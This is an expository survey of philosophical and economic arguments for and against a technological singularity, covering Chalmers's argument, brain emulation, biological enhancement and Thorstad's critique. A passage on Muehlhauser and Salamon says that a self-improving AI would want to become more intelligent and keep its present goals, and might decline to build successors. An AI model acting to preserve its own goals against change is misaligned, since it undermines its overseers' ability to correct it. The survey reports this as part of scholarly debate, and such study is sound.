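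Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because of competition. He thought every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country which outlaws it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This is a claim about politics, so evidence about machines can't establish it.

### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human being. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human being. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human being as that person is beyond a mouse. A critic who heard him give the argument as a talk complained on the website of IEET, the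 Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that he refused to define these terms, but the published paper does so. The argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers attaches the phrase "absent defeaters" to every line. He defines the time words loosely, without naming a calendar year, and says their precise values don't matter much. "Before long" might mean within centuries, and "soon after" within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon afters", which he rounds to within centuries, perhaps allowing an extra century. He thinks reading "soon after" as "within years" would also be reasonable, but he prefers the more cautious reading.

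He had expectations about dates but kept them out of the premises. He wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades of 2010, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion is too weak to matter. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade and human culture keeps developing, so ordinary growth would eventually reach superintelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers pointed out that three points a decade adds only 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to AI+ but not to AI++. So even a limit as loose as "within centuries" distinguishes his claim from the claim that intelligence will keep rising slowly.

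### From AI to AI+

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI. First, the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster.

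Some philosophers have argued that no computer can do what a brain does. Chalmers answers that an AI need not be a conventional computer, because engineers could build in whatever other physical processes the brain uses. Others have argued that a machine could behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers replies that he measures intelligence by behaviour, and that machines that behaved superintelligently would transform the world either way. He can't rule out a nonphysical process in the brain that affects behaviour and that nobody could reproduce, but he sees little evidence for one.

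The argument from evolution has a less obvious weakness, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined in their commentary. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve must live somewhere it did. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In his reply, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role and relied mainly on brain emulation.

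Chalmers bases the step to AI+ on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent. So the argument he trusts most for reaching AI makes the step to AI+ harder, because it leads to a kind of AI that people would not automatically know how to improve.

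Chalmers answers that emulated brains, running fast or in large groups, would help researchers find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption. The assumption matters less now than in 2010, because the strongest AI systems today come from machine learning, which he expected to be extendible.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ by repeating Good's step. The first AI+ exceeds its creators' intelligence by some amount and creates a machine that exceeds its own by at least as much, and so on until the machines reach AI++. The crucial assumption is what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

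More exactly, let G be a system's intelligence and G′ the highest intelligence of any system it can create. The thesis requires that if one system has 1.1 times the G of another, it also has at least 1.1 times the other's G′. Suppose that people have a G of 1 and can build a machine with a G of 1.1. That machine can build one with a G of at least 1.21, which can build one with a G of at least 1.331. This is the steady 10 percent growth in the table. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations of one suitable kind of machine are enough, so the growth doesn't have to continue forever and the thesis doesn't have to hold for every possible kind of mind.

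Whether the thesis is true depends partly on the scale used to measure intelligence. If successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, each scores twice as high as the one before. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines might score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the proportional gain would shrink with every generation. Chalmers therefore limits the argument to scales that agree well enough with people's intuitive judgements of intelligence. But people formed those judgements by comparing humans and animals, and it is unclear how far the judgements apply to minds more intelligent than either.

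His main evidence is that small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. He contrasts Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing important. However, this comparison is about how important an invention is, while the thesis is about how intelligent a designed mind is, and Turing's computer was important without being more intelligent than Turing.

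In a later paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad found this case not particularly strong, according to the Global Priorities Institute's summary. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but thinks a 10 percent increase in intelligence would more likely bring breakthroughs that make the next increase larger.

### Defeaters

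Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Defeaters can be situational, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or motivational, such as a ban on AI research or a general loss of interest in it.

The definition is deliberately narrow, because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would only establish that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns therefore don't count as a defeater. If they set in too early, the proportionality thesis is false and the argument fails.

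Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, most of them thought that the US government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. Vinge makes the same point about competition. But an AI+ might itself decline to create a successor, either because its designers had built it to decline or because it saw that a successor would not be in its interests.

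Someone can use this argument to hold that a singularity is likely without naming a year. Suppose they put the chance that no defeater will intervene at 80 percent. If none does, they give AI a 90 percent chance, AI+ a 90 percent chance if there is AI, and AI++ an 80 percent chance if there is AI+. Multiplying the four estimates gives superintelligence (AI++) about a 52 percent chance. They need high confidence at every step to get a result only slightly above one half.

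Chalmers concludes more cautiously that there is at least a prima facie case for an explosion absent defeaters, and that it is far from obvious that there will be defeaters, so people should take the hypothesis very seriously. His argument is still the clearest philosophical statement of a singularity that someone could think likely without giving a date. Its disadvantage is that nobody alive today could see a prediction of "within centuries" fail.

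### A case for this century

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute narrow the time limit to one century. In "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", their chapter in the collection introduced by Eden and colleagues, they argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it arrives, a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. By human-level AI they mean systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, a higher standard than Chalmers's, which is the average human.

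They distrust precise forecasts because experts often predict little better than laypeople and nearly everyone is overconfident. But they also think nobody can avoid predicting altogether. For example, a funder who decides against paying for AI safety research is already betting that AI is not near.

One method treats each year since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI research, as the toss of a weighted coin that might come up "AI". If the chance had been 10 percent a year, the probability of 56 years without AI would have been only 0.3 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been 57 percent. The long wait is therefore strong evidence against a high annual chance of AI, but it barely helps distinguish an expected wait of 200 years from one of two million.

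The coin also has the same weighting every year, though research effort changes. Muehlhauser and Salamon compare this to a man digging a ten-kilometre ditch at 100 metres a day. At that rate he would need 100 days, but fewer if 20 people with mechanical diggers came to help.

"Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" lists four things that might slow progress towards AI: the end of Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries, the collapse of society, and people's unwillingness to build AI. It lists seven that might speed it up: more hardware, better algorithms, larger datasets, advances in psychology and neuroscience, faster science in general, demand for cheap machine labour, and the advantages of being first to build AI. It gives figures for some of these, including a chess example for better algorithms. Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion in 1997 using about 1.5 trillion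 instructions per second, and Deep Junior did so in 2003 using a hundredth as many.

The lists show the direction of each influence but not its relative size, so nobody can add the influences up to get a probability. Muehlhauser and Salamon therefore conclude only that it would be misguided to be 90 percent confident either that AI will arrive this century or that it won't. They call their claim reasonable but not scientific.

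### The advantages of machine minds

Muehlhauser and Salamon explain why human-level AI might lead quickly to superintelligence by listing seven advantages that a machine mind could have over a human one.

| Advantage | Why it might matter |
| --- | --- |
| More computing resources | A human brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons, while a machine's "brain" could fill a warehouse. |
| Faster signals | Nerve signals travel at no more than about 75 metres per second. |
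| Longer sequences of steps | The brain cannot rapidly do a computation that takes more than about 100 steps in a row. |
| Copying | One trained mind could become as many as the available hardware can run. |
| Editing | Researchers could change a digital mind precisely and test the result. |
| Shared goals | Copies that want the same thing can avoid some conflicts that limit human groups. |
| Better reasoning | A machine could follow the best plan it has, however tedious. |

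Copying helps close the gap in Good's argument between outperforming one engineer and outperforming an industry. But several of these advantages make minds faster, larger or more numerous, not necessarily more intelligent. Muehlhauser and Salamon define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, divided by the resources used. They concede in a footnote that, on this definition, more computing resources would make a machine more powerful but not more intelligent.

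They also give a reason why machines would want to improve themselves, which bears on Chalmers's worry about unwilling machines. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to become more intelligent, because that would make the goal easier to achieve. By the same reasoning, it would want to keep its present goals. An AI that wasn't sure whether a successor would share its goals would have a reason not to build the successor, as well as a reason to improve itself.

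People would slow the process as long as any part of the design work required them. In another footnote, Muehlhauser and Salamon use an example from Hanson to show how abruptly this could change. If machines do their share of the work almost instantly, increasing that share from 50 to 51 percent makes little difference, because people still have 49 percent to do, but increasing it from 98 to 99 percent halves the remaining human work.

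In his printed comment on the chapter, Hanson disputes whether AI is special. He argues that human capacity has been growing faster and faster, in a few large jumps from primates to humans to farmers to industry, and that values change faster when capacity grows faster. He concludes that older generations can expect to share the world with more powerful descendants whose values they dislike, whether or not those descendants are machines.

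Hanson comes closer to arguing for gradual progress in another comment in the book, on a chapter by James Miller. Miller imagines a single firm that builds an AI and remakes the world before anyone else can react. Hanson finds this quite unlikely, and points out that the firm develops the entire system at once instead of selling one small part of it or slightly improving an earlier version. If AI improves through many small contributions from many firms, the whole economy in effect designs each new machine. A machine that surpassed any single person might then add little to what the economy could already do. The economy could still accelerate, but no single machine would set off the explosion.

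### Faster minds and more intelligent minds

Good's explosion is an increase in intelligence, but in 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an explosion in speed, in which machines become faster but not necessarily more intelligent. Suppose that AIs doing research need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that they run on the computers they design. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so this is a finite-time singularity, reached after four years.

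Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers who would notice if a society of software minds in a virtual world sped up. If the computers start to run everything in that world a thousand times faster, its clocks speed up along with its inhabitants. By those clocks, a conversation still takes ten minutes and a hard problem still takes a year. The inhabitants would not seem more intelligent to one another, and they might not notice that anything had changed.

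Outside human observers would notice the speed at first. They could record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further behind. Hutter expects that they would eventually stop recognising what they saw as intelligence, partly because maximally compressed information looks like random noise. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither outsiders nor insiders experience one.

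Chalmers replied that the speedup would probably be uneven, so the inhabitants would have something slower to compare themselves with. If only some of them moved to faster computers, those still running at the old speed would see the others solve a year-long problem in a few hours and might well call them more intelligent.

Speed alone can also achieve less than one might expect. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Chalmers gives a more impressive example, a being that could do in one second what took hundreds of geniuses five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The examples differ because the physicists were able to solve their problem given enough time, which a dog never could.

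In Good's argument, speed can partly substitute for intelligence. Engineers in 2000 designed far better computers than engineers in 1950, mostly because they could build on fifty more years of work. Human-level software minds that did fifty years of research in a month might make similar progress, which makes "soon after" more plausible. But this doesn't support the proportionality thesis, because if the next improvement is beyond a mind's ability, thinking faster only means it gets stuck sooner.

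### What the replies left unproved

Of the 26 commentaries, Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed the prediction of a singularity and about seven that wholeheartedly rejected it. Only three of those seven examined his premises in detail. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers allowed one century to simulate neurons and their connections, another for whatever else matters inside the brain, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these estimates reasonable but not science.

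The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class, and so can never reach AI++. Chalmers answered that minds within a single class can differ enormously. If human minds are equivalent to ordinary computers, for example, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the top of it.

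Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can approach a limit, as the halving gains in the table do. Chalmers replied that he had defined each improvement as at least a fixed size, so the gains can't keep shrinking. This answers the formal objection but doesn't show that machines will be able to make improvements of that size. Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, only that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence. Even if it hasn't, further improvements might be too small or too difficult.

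Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. A teacher at one of his talks had found a good way to test it. If we taught someone to teach better than any existing teacher, this superteacher could produce even better teachers, since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect one, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suspects that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns. Designers of machines can replace the hardware, so there is reason to expect them to get further, but this doesn't show how much further.

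It is also unproved that the abilities people care about would improve together. Chalmers notes that the argument works for any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, so it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. But machines could then become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at science, war or making peace. Abilities tend to go together in people, but it is far from obvious that they would in machines.

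## The argument from enhanced humans and emulated brains

In the survey's second scenario, the superintelligent minds are people or copies of people. Biologists might raise human intelligence by editing genes, or engineers might copy a human brain into a computer and run it there. Both routes start from a mind that already works, so someone who doubts that programmers will ever build one from scratch can still expect superintelligence. The two routes would take very different amounts of time.

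### Pearce's biointelligence explosion

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) makes the case for the biological route. He expects parents to start by choosing among embryos and later to edit their children's genes before birth. More intelligent children could grow up to be better genetic engineers, so this is Good's loop with people in place of machines. However, Pearce thinks this process would take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, which he considers too slow to call a singularity.

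Pearce instead expects an intelligence explosion to come from adults who edit the genes in their own living cells. They would not have to wait for a new generation, because someone who had improved their own reasoning could use it to plan the next edit. AI would help by simulating edits before anyone tried them. He expects this to begin later this century, and he thinks people are more likely to merge with AI than to be replaced by it.

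Pearce gives the example of a 1999 experiment in which the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. A person who tried the same thing might then edit a second gene to dull the pain, and that edit could have side effects too. Pearce admits that the complications soon multiply and that proper trials would take decades, but he expects "biohackers" to go ahead without official approval.

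In a comment printed after the chapter, the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh doubts that biohackers would get far. In the 1980s, roboticists tried to build intelligence in layers, testing each simple behaviour before adding a more complex one. The second layer caused errors in the first, and by the fourth, dealing with side effects took more work than the original design. Nourbakhsh expects biohackers to spend their time undoing unintended consequences too. To avoid this, they would need a simulator that could show what an edit would do to a whole person. Nobody has one, and he doesn't think faster computers alone will provide it.

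Pearce's timetable has a serious problem. A simulator that could predict how an edit would change someone's mind would have to include something close to an emulation of their brain, so the fast version of the biological route seems to depend on the computer route succeeding first.

### Why Pearce doubts that computers can be full minds

Pearce would resist that conclusion, because he doubts that an ordinary digital computer can have conscious experiences. His main reason is the binding problem. Different groups of brain cells process the colour, shape and movement of a ball, but a person sees a single moving red ball. Brain damage can destroy this unity. People with simultanagnosia, for example, can see only one object at a time. Pearce argues that a digital computer performs many separate operations but has no single subject that experiences them together. He expects computers to excel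 at formal reasoning but never to understand what pain or colour is like, and he thinks a full superintelligence would need that understanding.

Pearce suggests that the brain achieves its unity through quantum coherence, a state in which many particles behave as one system. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that heat would destroy any large state like this in the brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which seems far too short to play a role in thought. Pearce proposes that the brain passes through a very rapid series of these states. He acknowledges that this is not a mainstream view and that his case against digital minds isn't decisive.

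Even if Pearce is right, Good's argument survives because, as Chalmers pointed out, it depends on behaviour. Pearce's view is a stronger objection to brain emulation, because a digital copy of a person would then lack something the person has. It also makes his own proposal harder to carry out. If ordinary computers can't reproduce a mind, they may not be able to predict how a genetic edit would affect one. He suggests using quantum computers to make these predictions.

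### Scan, model, run

Whole brain emulation would copy a particular brain so that the copy thinks as the original did. Chalmers relied mainly on this method for the step to AI. In *Embracing Competitive Balance*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who says he coined the term in 2000, describes three tasks for researchers: finding out how much detail matters, building tools that can measure a brain in that detail, and then reproducing its structure and functions in another medium, such as a computer.

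Koene distinguishes emulation from simulation with the example of a dishwasher. Suppose fifty programs can control its temperature. A programmer who studies all fifty and writes another that does the same job has made a simulation. Copying one of the fifty line by line makes an emulation. Similarly, a model built from the average properties of many rats' brains might produce realistic brain waves, but it would not have any one rat's memories.

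This method is attractive because researchers only need to understand the brain's small parts and how they connect, not how the whole brain produces a mind. Once the copy runs, its owners can save it, duplicate it and move it to faster hardware. Koene wants people to have these advantages before an AI surpasses them, because he sees no way to guarantee that a machine that keeps learning will stay friendly.

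### Bray's objection and Koene's reply

The biologist Dennis Bray thinks proponents of brain emulation underestimate what they would have to copy. In "Brain Versus Machine", another chapter in the collection edited by Eden and colleagues, he points out that a single synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, contains many hundreds of kinds of protein. These proteins change as an animal learns. The brain also acquires its abilities through years of development in a body that interacts with the world.

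Bray's best example is a simulation that a team at IBM announced in 2009. It had a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, about as many as a cat's brain has. But Bray calls it less effective than an electric kettle. Its neurons were little more than switches, and it had essentially no contact with the outside world, so it could not smell food or tell day from night.

He also describes a talk at a 2010 conference about reverse engineering the brain. A man lying on a stretcher asked why the nerve disease ALS was still incurable if scientists understood the affected cells so well. Koene answers in his printed reply that repairing something is often harder than replacing it. Engineers can design a computer chip, for example, but they don't usually repair a broken one.

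On the chemistry, Koene replies that a model needs only enough detail to reproduce each neuron's response to its inputs. If a molecule switches a neuron between two modes, the model might need only a single bit to record the neuron's current mode. He can also answer the point about development, because a scan of an adult brain would capture the results of that development without repeating it.

The answer about development is convincing. The answer about chemistry assumes that researchers can find a short description of what each molecule does, which Bray doubts. The copy would also have to keep learning, so it would need the processes that change a brain as well as a record of the brain's state when scanned.

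Researchers have since moved some way towards Bray's view. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) includes ion concentrations, receptor density and chemical tags on proteins in its description of the brain's state. A scientist interviewed by MIT's McGovern Institute said that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. These researchers treat the chemistry as more data to collect, so they accept Bray's facts but don't share his pessimism.

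### Where brain mapping stands

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent review. Zanichelli and colleagues require a minimal emulation to include nearly all the neurons, their different types and an accurate map of their synapses, and to run at the timescale on which neurons fire. Their main finding is that the field lacks experimental data, not computers or algorithms. They report that by 2025 nobody had recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain.

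Researchers have made more progress in mapping the wiring. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the review, puts the cost at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030, a halving roughly every three years. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost between $85 billion and $100 billion. The announcement of the review, *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, describes a widening gap between the size of the brains researchers can map and their much more limited ability to record what the neurons do.

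Zanichelli and colleagues think that faithful emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and bees, might be possible within a decade for a few hundred million dollars. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a person about a million times as many. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that human brains will eventually be emulated, though probably not for a few decades.

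In 2012, Koene also expected the work to take a few decades. The neuroscientist Henry Markram said in 2009 that he could build a human brain in ten years, but he didn't. Missing that deadline counts against his estimate of the difficulty, but not against the claim that emulation is possible.

### Generations, copies and dates

People who edit embryos have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, or closer to thirty if the children are to become geneticists and design the next set of edits. In the earlier example of Good's loop, 49 rounds of 10 percent improvement produced a hundredfold gain. The table shows how long 49 rounds would take by different methods. The figures for adults and emulations are invented to show the scale of the difference.

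| Method | Time for one round | Time for 49 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing embryos | 20 to 30 years | 980 to 1,470 years |
| Editing adults, with long trials | 10 years | 490 years |
| Editing adults, with a year's observation | 1 year | 49 years |
| Emulated researchers who need 20 years of work per round but run 100 times faster than people | 73 days | About 10 years |

The emulations in the last row do the same twenty years of work as a human generation, but they experience those years in 73 days. How many copies can run, and how fast, depends on hardware, and the first emulation might run more slowly than a person. The table also assumes that every round brings the same gain.

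Forecasters can have different kinds of confidence about dates for the two routes. They can be almost certain that embryo editing will not produce a superintelligence by 2050, because a child conceived in 2027 would be only about 22 by then and there would hardly be time for a second round. People would also see the change coming, since each generation would grow up among the others.

Most of the uncertainty about emulation is about when it would begin. Researchers might produce the first human emulation in thirty years or in a hundred, depending partly on how much of the brain's chemistry they have to simulate. The remaining steps could then take much less time than the margin of error in that forecast. Someone could therefore reasonably be confident that emulation would bring rapid change without knowing in which half of the century it would begin.

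### Roden's disconnection thesis

In "The Disconnection Thesis", also in the 2012 collection, the philosopher David Roden describes the break without relying on genes, emulations or any other particular technology. He starts with the network that people form with their tools, languages, institutions and domestic animals. Something belongs to this network if it depends on the network to function and contributes to it in some way, so even a toothbrush belongs. A being becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to leave the network and survive independently, and its descendants are posthuman too.

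Roden's definition avoids having to say what is essential to being human, and it separates the break with humanity from superintelligence. A machine that could find its own energy and build its own replacements would be posthuman in his sense, even if it were much less intelligent than a brilliant emulation in a data centre, which would not qualify while people powered and repaired it. Independence of this kind should be easier to check than superintelligence.

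But Roden's thesis can't support a forecast, because he argues only that a disconnection is possible, and he allows that it could happen gradually. He also thinks nobody can work out what posthumans would be like before they exist, or identify the technology responsible until it is nearly ready. He compares this to the nineteenth-century logic of Boole and Frege, which later shaped programming languages in ways nobody at the time could have predicted. If he is right, people may get little warning of a disconnection, whichever route leads to it.

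### A slower companion and a route in

Genetic enhancement could happen alongside the machine scenario, but more slowly. It could make some future researchers more intelligent, but AI would have decades to develop while the first edited children grew up. Pearce's faster version requires powerful AI from the start.

Emulation is better seen as a route to the machine scenario, because a running emulation is a machine mind. Koene himself counts it as a form of artificial general intelligence. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a similar point and warns that an emulated person could become very powerful by thinking fast and modifying their own mind. Whether this led to an intelligence explosion would depend on the same conditions as for any other AI.

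Brain emulation is probably not the quickest route. Bray had doubts about copying brains, but he thought in 2012 that machines might match people at any specified intellectual task within a decade, using methods that draw little on biology. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. The memo *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* asks whether emulations could arrive in time to reduce the risks from the first superintelligent AI, whereas Koene hoped they would come first.

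Emulation still gives someone a reason to think a singularity likely without naming a year. Suppose they put the chance that other kinds of AI will eventually lead to superintelligence at 60 percent, and the chance that emulation will do so if those fail at 30 percent. Emulation then adds 12 points, for a total of 72 percent, and they don't need to know when anyone will finish scanning a brain to make this estimate.

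## The case that no singularity will come

Someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 60 or 70 percent assumes that once machines can improve machines, the improvement will go far. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for this. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes only the growth that others expect to follow, so his case doesn't weaken each time an AI system matches people at another task.

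### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad borrows the ideas of acceleration and discontinuity from Eden and colleagues. In the version of the hypothesis he examines, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate, and this growth has to continue until the machines are far more intelligent than people. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion in the 2012 collection, set the minimum for this at 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

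Exponential growth may be too slow to produce a singularity. If intelligence grew 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take 20 years. Most defenders therefore expect growth with a finite-time singularity, meaning that intelligence approaches infinity by a fixed time. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

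A reader commenting on an online summary of Thorstad's working paper for the Global Priorities Institute asked why the growth had to be sustained, since a few days of it might be enough. The answer was that a short burst would be like the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader replied that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own future, however much more intelligent machines become after that. If that is right, a singularity needs much less growth than Thorstad requires, and the obstacles he describes could prevent one only if they took effect soon after machines reached the human level.

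### Ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks. The easy discoveries are made first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

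The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) found the same pattern in computer chips. Research productivity, the progress that a given amount of research yields, fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same problem, because the easier discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

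The figure for chips allows a rough test of this. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling needed about 14 percent more research than the one before. With a fixed amount of research per year, each doubling would take 14 percent longer than the last. But suppose that AI systems do all the research, and better chips let them do more of it. If doubling chip density doubles the research they can do per year, each doubling takes only 57 percent as long as the last. If the first takes two years, infinitely many fit into less than five years. If doubling chip density adds only 10 percent to the research they can do per year, each doubling takes about 4 percent longer than the last, and progress slows.

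No real chip industry could follow the fast case for long, because it has to build factories. But falling productivity alone does not prevent acceleration, which depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad notes that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research machines could supply. He also rightly warns that even a small fall in productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement, but growth in research effort compounds too. After ten doublings in the fast case, the next doubling needs nearly four times as much research as the first did, while the machines can do about a thousand times as much research as they could at the start.

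*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which ideas arrive at random. The model has a similar threshold, with an explosion almost certain if a measure of the returns to research is above 1 and impossible otherwise. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also finds that, in economic models where growth comes from ideas, automating research could produce explosive growth, but it calls the evidence on returns to software research mixed.

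### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The slowest step in a process can hold up the rest. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad doubts that every step in improving AI can become thousands of times faster, because better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate large amounts of energy.

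Bottlenecks are a good objection to a takeoff that lasts a few days, but a weaker one to a singularity, since research that became ten times faster would still fit a decade of progress into a year. To keep progress near its present pace, a bottleneck would have to affect a large share of the work and have no workaround.

Thorstad suspects that software may have a bottleneck too, because some algorithms have been studied for so long that they may be close to the best possible. Kurzweil's reply to Modis in the 2012 collection gives a counterexample from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that one production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Mathematicians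 had been working on linear programming since the 1940s, so decades of study had not used up the improvements. But a gain in speed on one kind of problem doesn't show that general intelligence can improve as much.

The physical limits on chips are easier to establish. The best circuits that Thorstad cites have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing them more densely makes overheating harder to avoid, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He expects any way of improving AI to meet limits like these eventually. He is surely right, but this could happen well after machines have become superintelligent. Even if transistors can't shrink further, engineers can still use more chips or write better software.

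### More computing, smaller gains

Even if computer hardware keeps improving, machine intelligence may improve more slowly. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. Thorstad also notes that the largest number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

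The chess result depends on the scale. Elo ratings turn a ratio of expected scores into a difference in points. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. So when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against its older versions grow exponentially. But defenders of the singularity hypothesis still need to say which scale measures the kind of intelligence that matters. Thorstad asks them for a scale on which performance has consistently grown exponentially, and says nobody has supplied one.

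The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, answer Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They assume by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective computing power. A commenter objected that giving a chatbot twice as much time to think does not make its results twice as good. Kirk-Giannini answered with the example of Ava, a talented engineer whom a laboratory can copy. The copies can work on different questions, and each is as able as Ava, whereas a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to take weaker candidates.

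The commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree. This seems right for identical copies, though a laboratory could train the copies differently. The example still weakens Thorstad's objection, because adding machines could increase research effort quickly even if each machine's intelligence improved slowly.

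### Where the burden of proof lies

Thorstad calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it starts with a low probability and needs strong evidence to become credible. How low depends on what one compares it with. World population grew at an accelerating rate for most of the last million years, so further acceleration would be less surprising if one takes that record as a guide. But the record also includes the last sixty years, in which the acceleration ended.

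His 2022 working paper, also called *Against the singularity hypothesis*, described the growth assumptions as "implausible". The abstract of the published version calls them "undersupported", a milder criticism, although he still considers the hypothesis improbable. An undersupported claim may be true, so someone who accepts only the milder criticism has reason to lower their confidence in a singularity, but not to be confident that none will come.

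Thorstad finds the existing arguments too weak to meet this burden. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large gains will continue through many generations of machines. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show that intelligence brings design ability.

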